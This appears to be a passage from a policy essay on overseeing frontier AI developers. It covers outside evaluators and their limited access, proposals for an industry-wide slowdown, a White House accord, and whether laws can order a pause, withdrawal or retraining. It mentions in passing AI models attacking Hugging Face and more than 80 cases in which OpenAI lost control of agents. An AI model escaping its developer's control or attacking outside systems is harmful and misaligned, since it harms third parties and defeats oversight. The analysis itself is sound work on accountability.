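Money is less of a problem for METR than for many auditors. It takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Goodfire's position is less clear, since its findings are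 mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and thezvi compares its role to contract work.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. The companies choose their evaluators, so one that criticises too sharply might not be invited back. METR works at both companies, so a type of fault it tends to miss could go undetected at both.

METR's access lets it see more than the public can, but reviewing a report gives it no power to stop a training run. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and on five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version in ways the review had anticipated.

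Earlier work at OpenAI was more constrained. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system under escort. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One member said the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

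Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter demanding independent reviews, broad access, and protection of evaluators from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

### Slowing down together

The AI employees' letter of July 2026 called for slower development. It did not bind any company, but it gave executives some reason to think that researchers who could defeat a pause by quitting would accept a slowdown that applied to every rival.

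Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers, though some might refuse. In his essay, published the same week, Amodei proposed that after embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not propose to halt training, but he thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on safety work.

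An agreement among developers to slow down together would directly reduce race pressure. In the threshold model, the company gives up all three corrections when a lost week costs 12. If an agreement halved that cost to 6, a pause would cost 48, a withdrawal 42 and retraining 34, and the company would make all three. An agreement would reduce revenue dependence less, because developers would still owe the same amount for chips.

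Such an agreement could run into US competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to limit output or delay products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Each company would also have to know that the others were complying. Evaluators inside every company could confirm this by checking what it does "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR's present task at OpenAI wouldn't be enough, because an evaluator who sees one training run can't confirm that the company has slowed its other runs.

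Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Even under a successful agreement, if every developer resumes after passing the same test and that test misses a danger, no careful company will be left to notice it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports at the time, it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and it contains no commitment to slow down. RBC-Ukraine reports that it could strengthen safety culture and put a check on leaders, but that it leaves open how independent reviews should work. The Accord may also have made a weaker standard respectable. ITPro reports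 that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

### What the law can order

Laws can still constrain a company when its own safeguards fail, because executives can't waive them. But most laws written for advanced AI require companies to disclose information and leave decisions about pausing, withdrawing and retraining to the companies themselves.

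| Law | Can an authority order a pause in training? | A withdrawal? | Retraining? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes | Not by name, but it can demand measures that reduce a serious risk | Testing, documentation, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | No | Published safety framework, incident reports |
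| Illinois | No | No | No | Disclosure and independent audits |

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the European market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't depend on the company's sales, so it comes close to the outside body in the calculation, at least for withdrawal. But the AI Act largely exempts research on models before they reach the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face included some that OpenAI never planned to release. The Commission also needs good information, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code of practice accompanying the Act doesn't define the "appropriate" access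 that developers should give outside evaluators.

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own published framework. That makes a pause promised in the framework partly enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of sales at OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, does not forbid companies to release models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although an earlier version would have.

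American authorities can sometimes do more with older laws. The federal government used export controls, which Congress did not design for faulty models, to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. California is suing OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit seeks an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge who granted such an order could in effect impose a pause by forbidding certain tests until OpenAI complied.

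That order would matter more than the fines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents. If a court counted each case once against each of the two named OpenAI defendants, the fines would total about $400,000, though it might count violations quite differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be much more.

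A state can share a company's financial interests too. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit shows that this money hasn't stopped California from acting. But an official deciding whether to force a long pause would know how much revenue the state might lose, and that could influence the decision.

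Anthropic's policy proposals include government authority to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

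Amodei also wants to keep existing liability rules, so that obeying the new law would not shield a company from lawsuits. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this but doubts that reports and audits will restrain a company determined to get around them. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another to guide its own decisions. He also asks how Amodei would find out that safe development was impossible, which is a fair question about any promise that takes effect only if a leader changes his or her own mind.

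### Evidence an assessor could request

An assessor who wanted to know whether one developer's decisions share a cause could ask for:

- **The approvers.** Who made or could have overruled each decision to pause, withdraw or retrain over the past two years, and what shares or bonuses they held. The same few names throughout would suggest that one person's error could defeat all three.
- **The briefings.** What those people read before deciding, alongside the original reports from staff. If several decisions relied on one summary, its omissions affected them all.
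- **The refusals.** Every correction that staff proposed and leaders rejected or postponed, with the dates of product launches, funding rounds and rivals' releases.
- **The rule changes.** Each change to a threshold or trigger, with the test results that came shortly before it.
- **The limits on outsiders.** What evaluators asked to see, whom they asked to meet, what the company refused, and which passages it removed from their reports.
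- **A rehearsal.** A timed exercise in which someone other than the chief executive orders a run stopped and a model restored to an earlier version, preferably in the month before a major launch.
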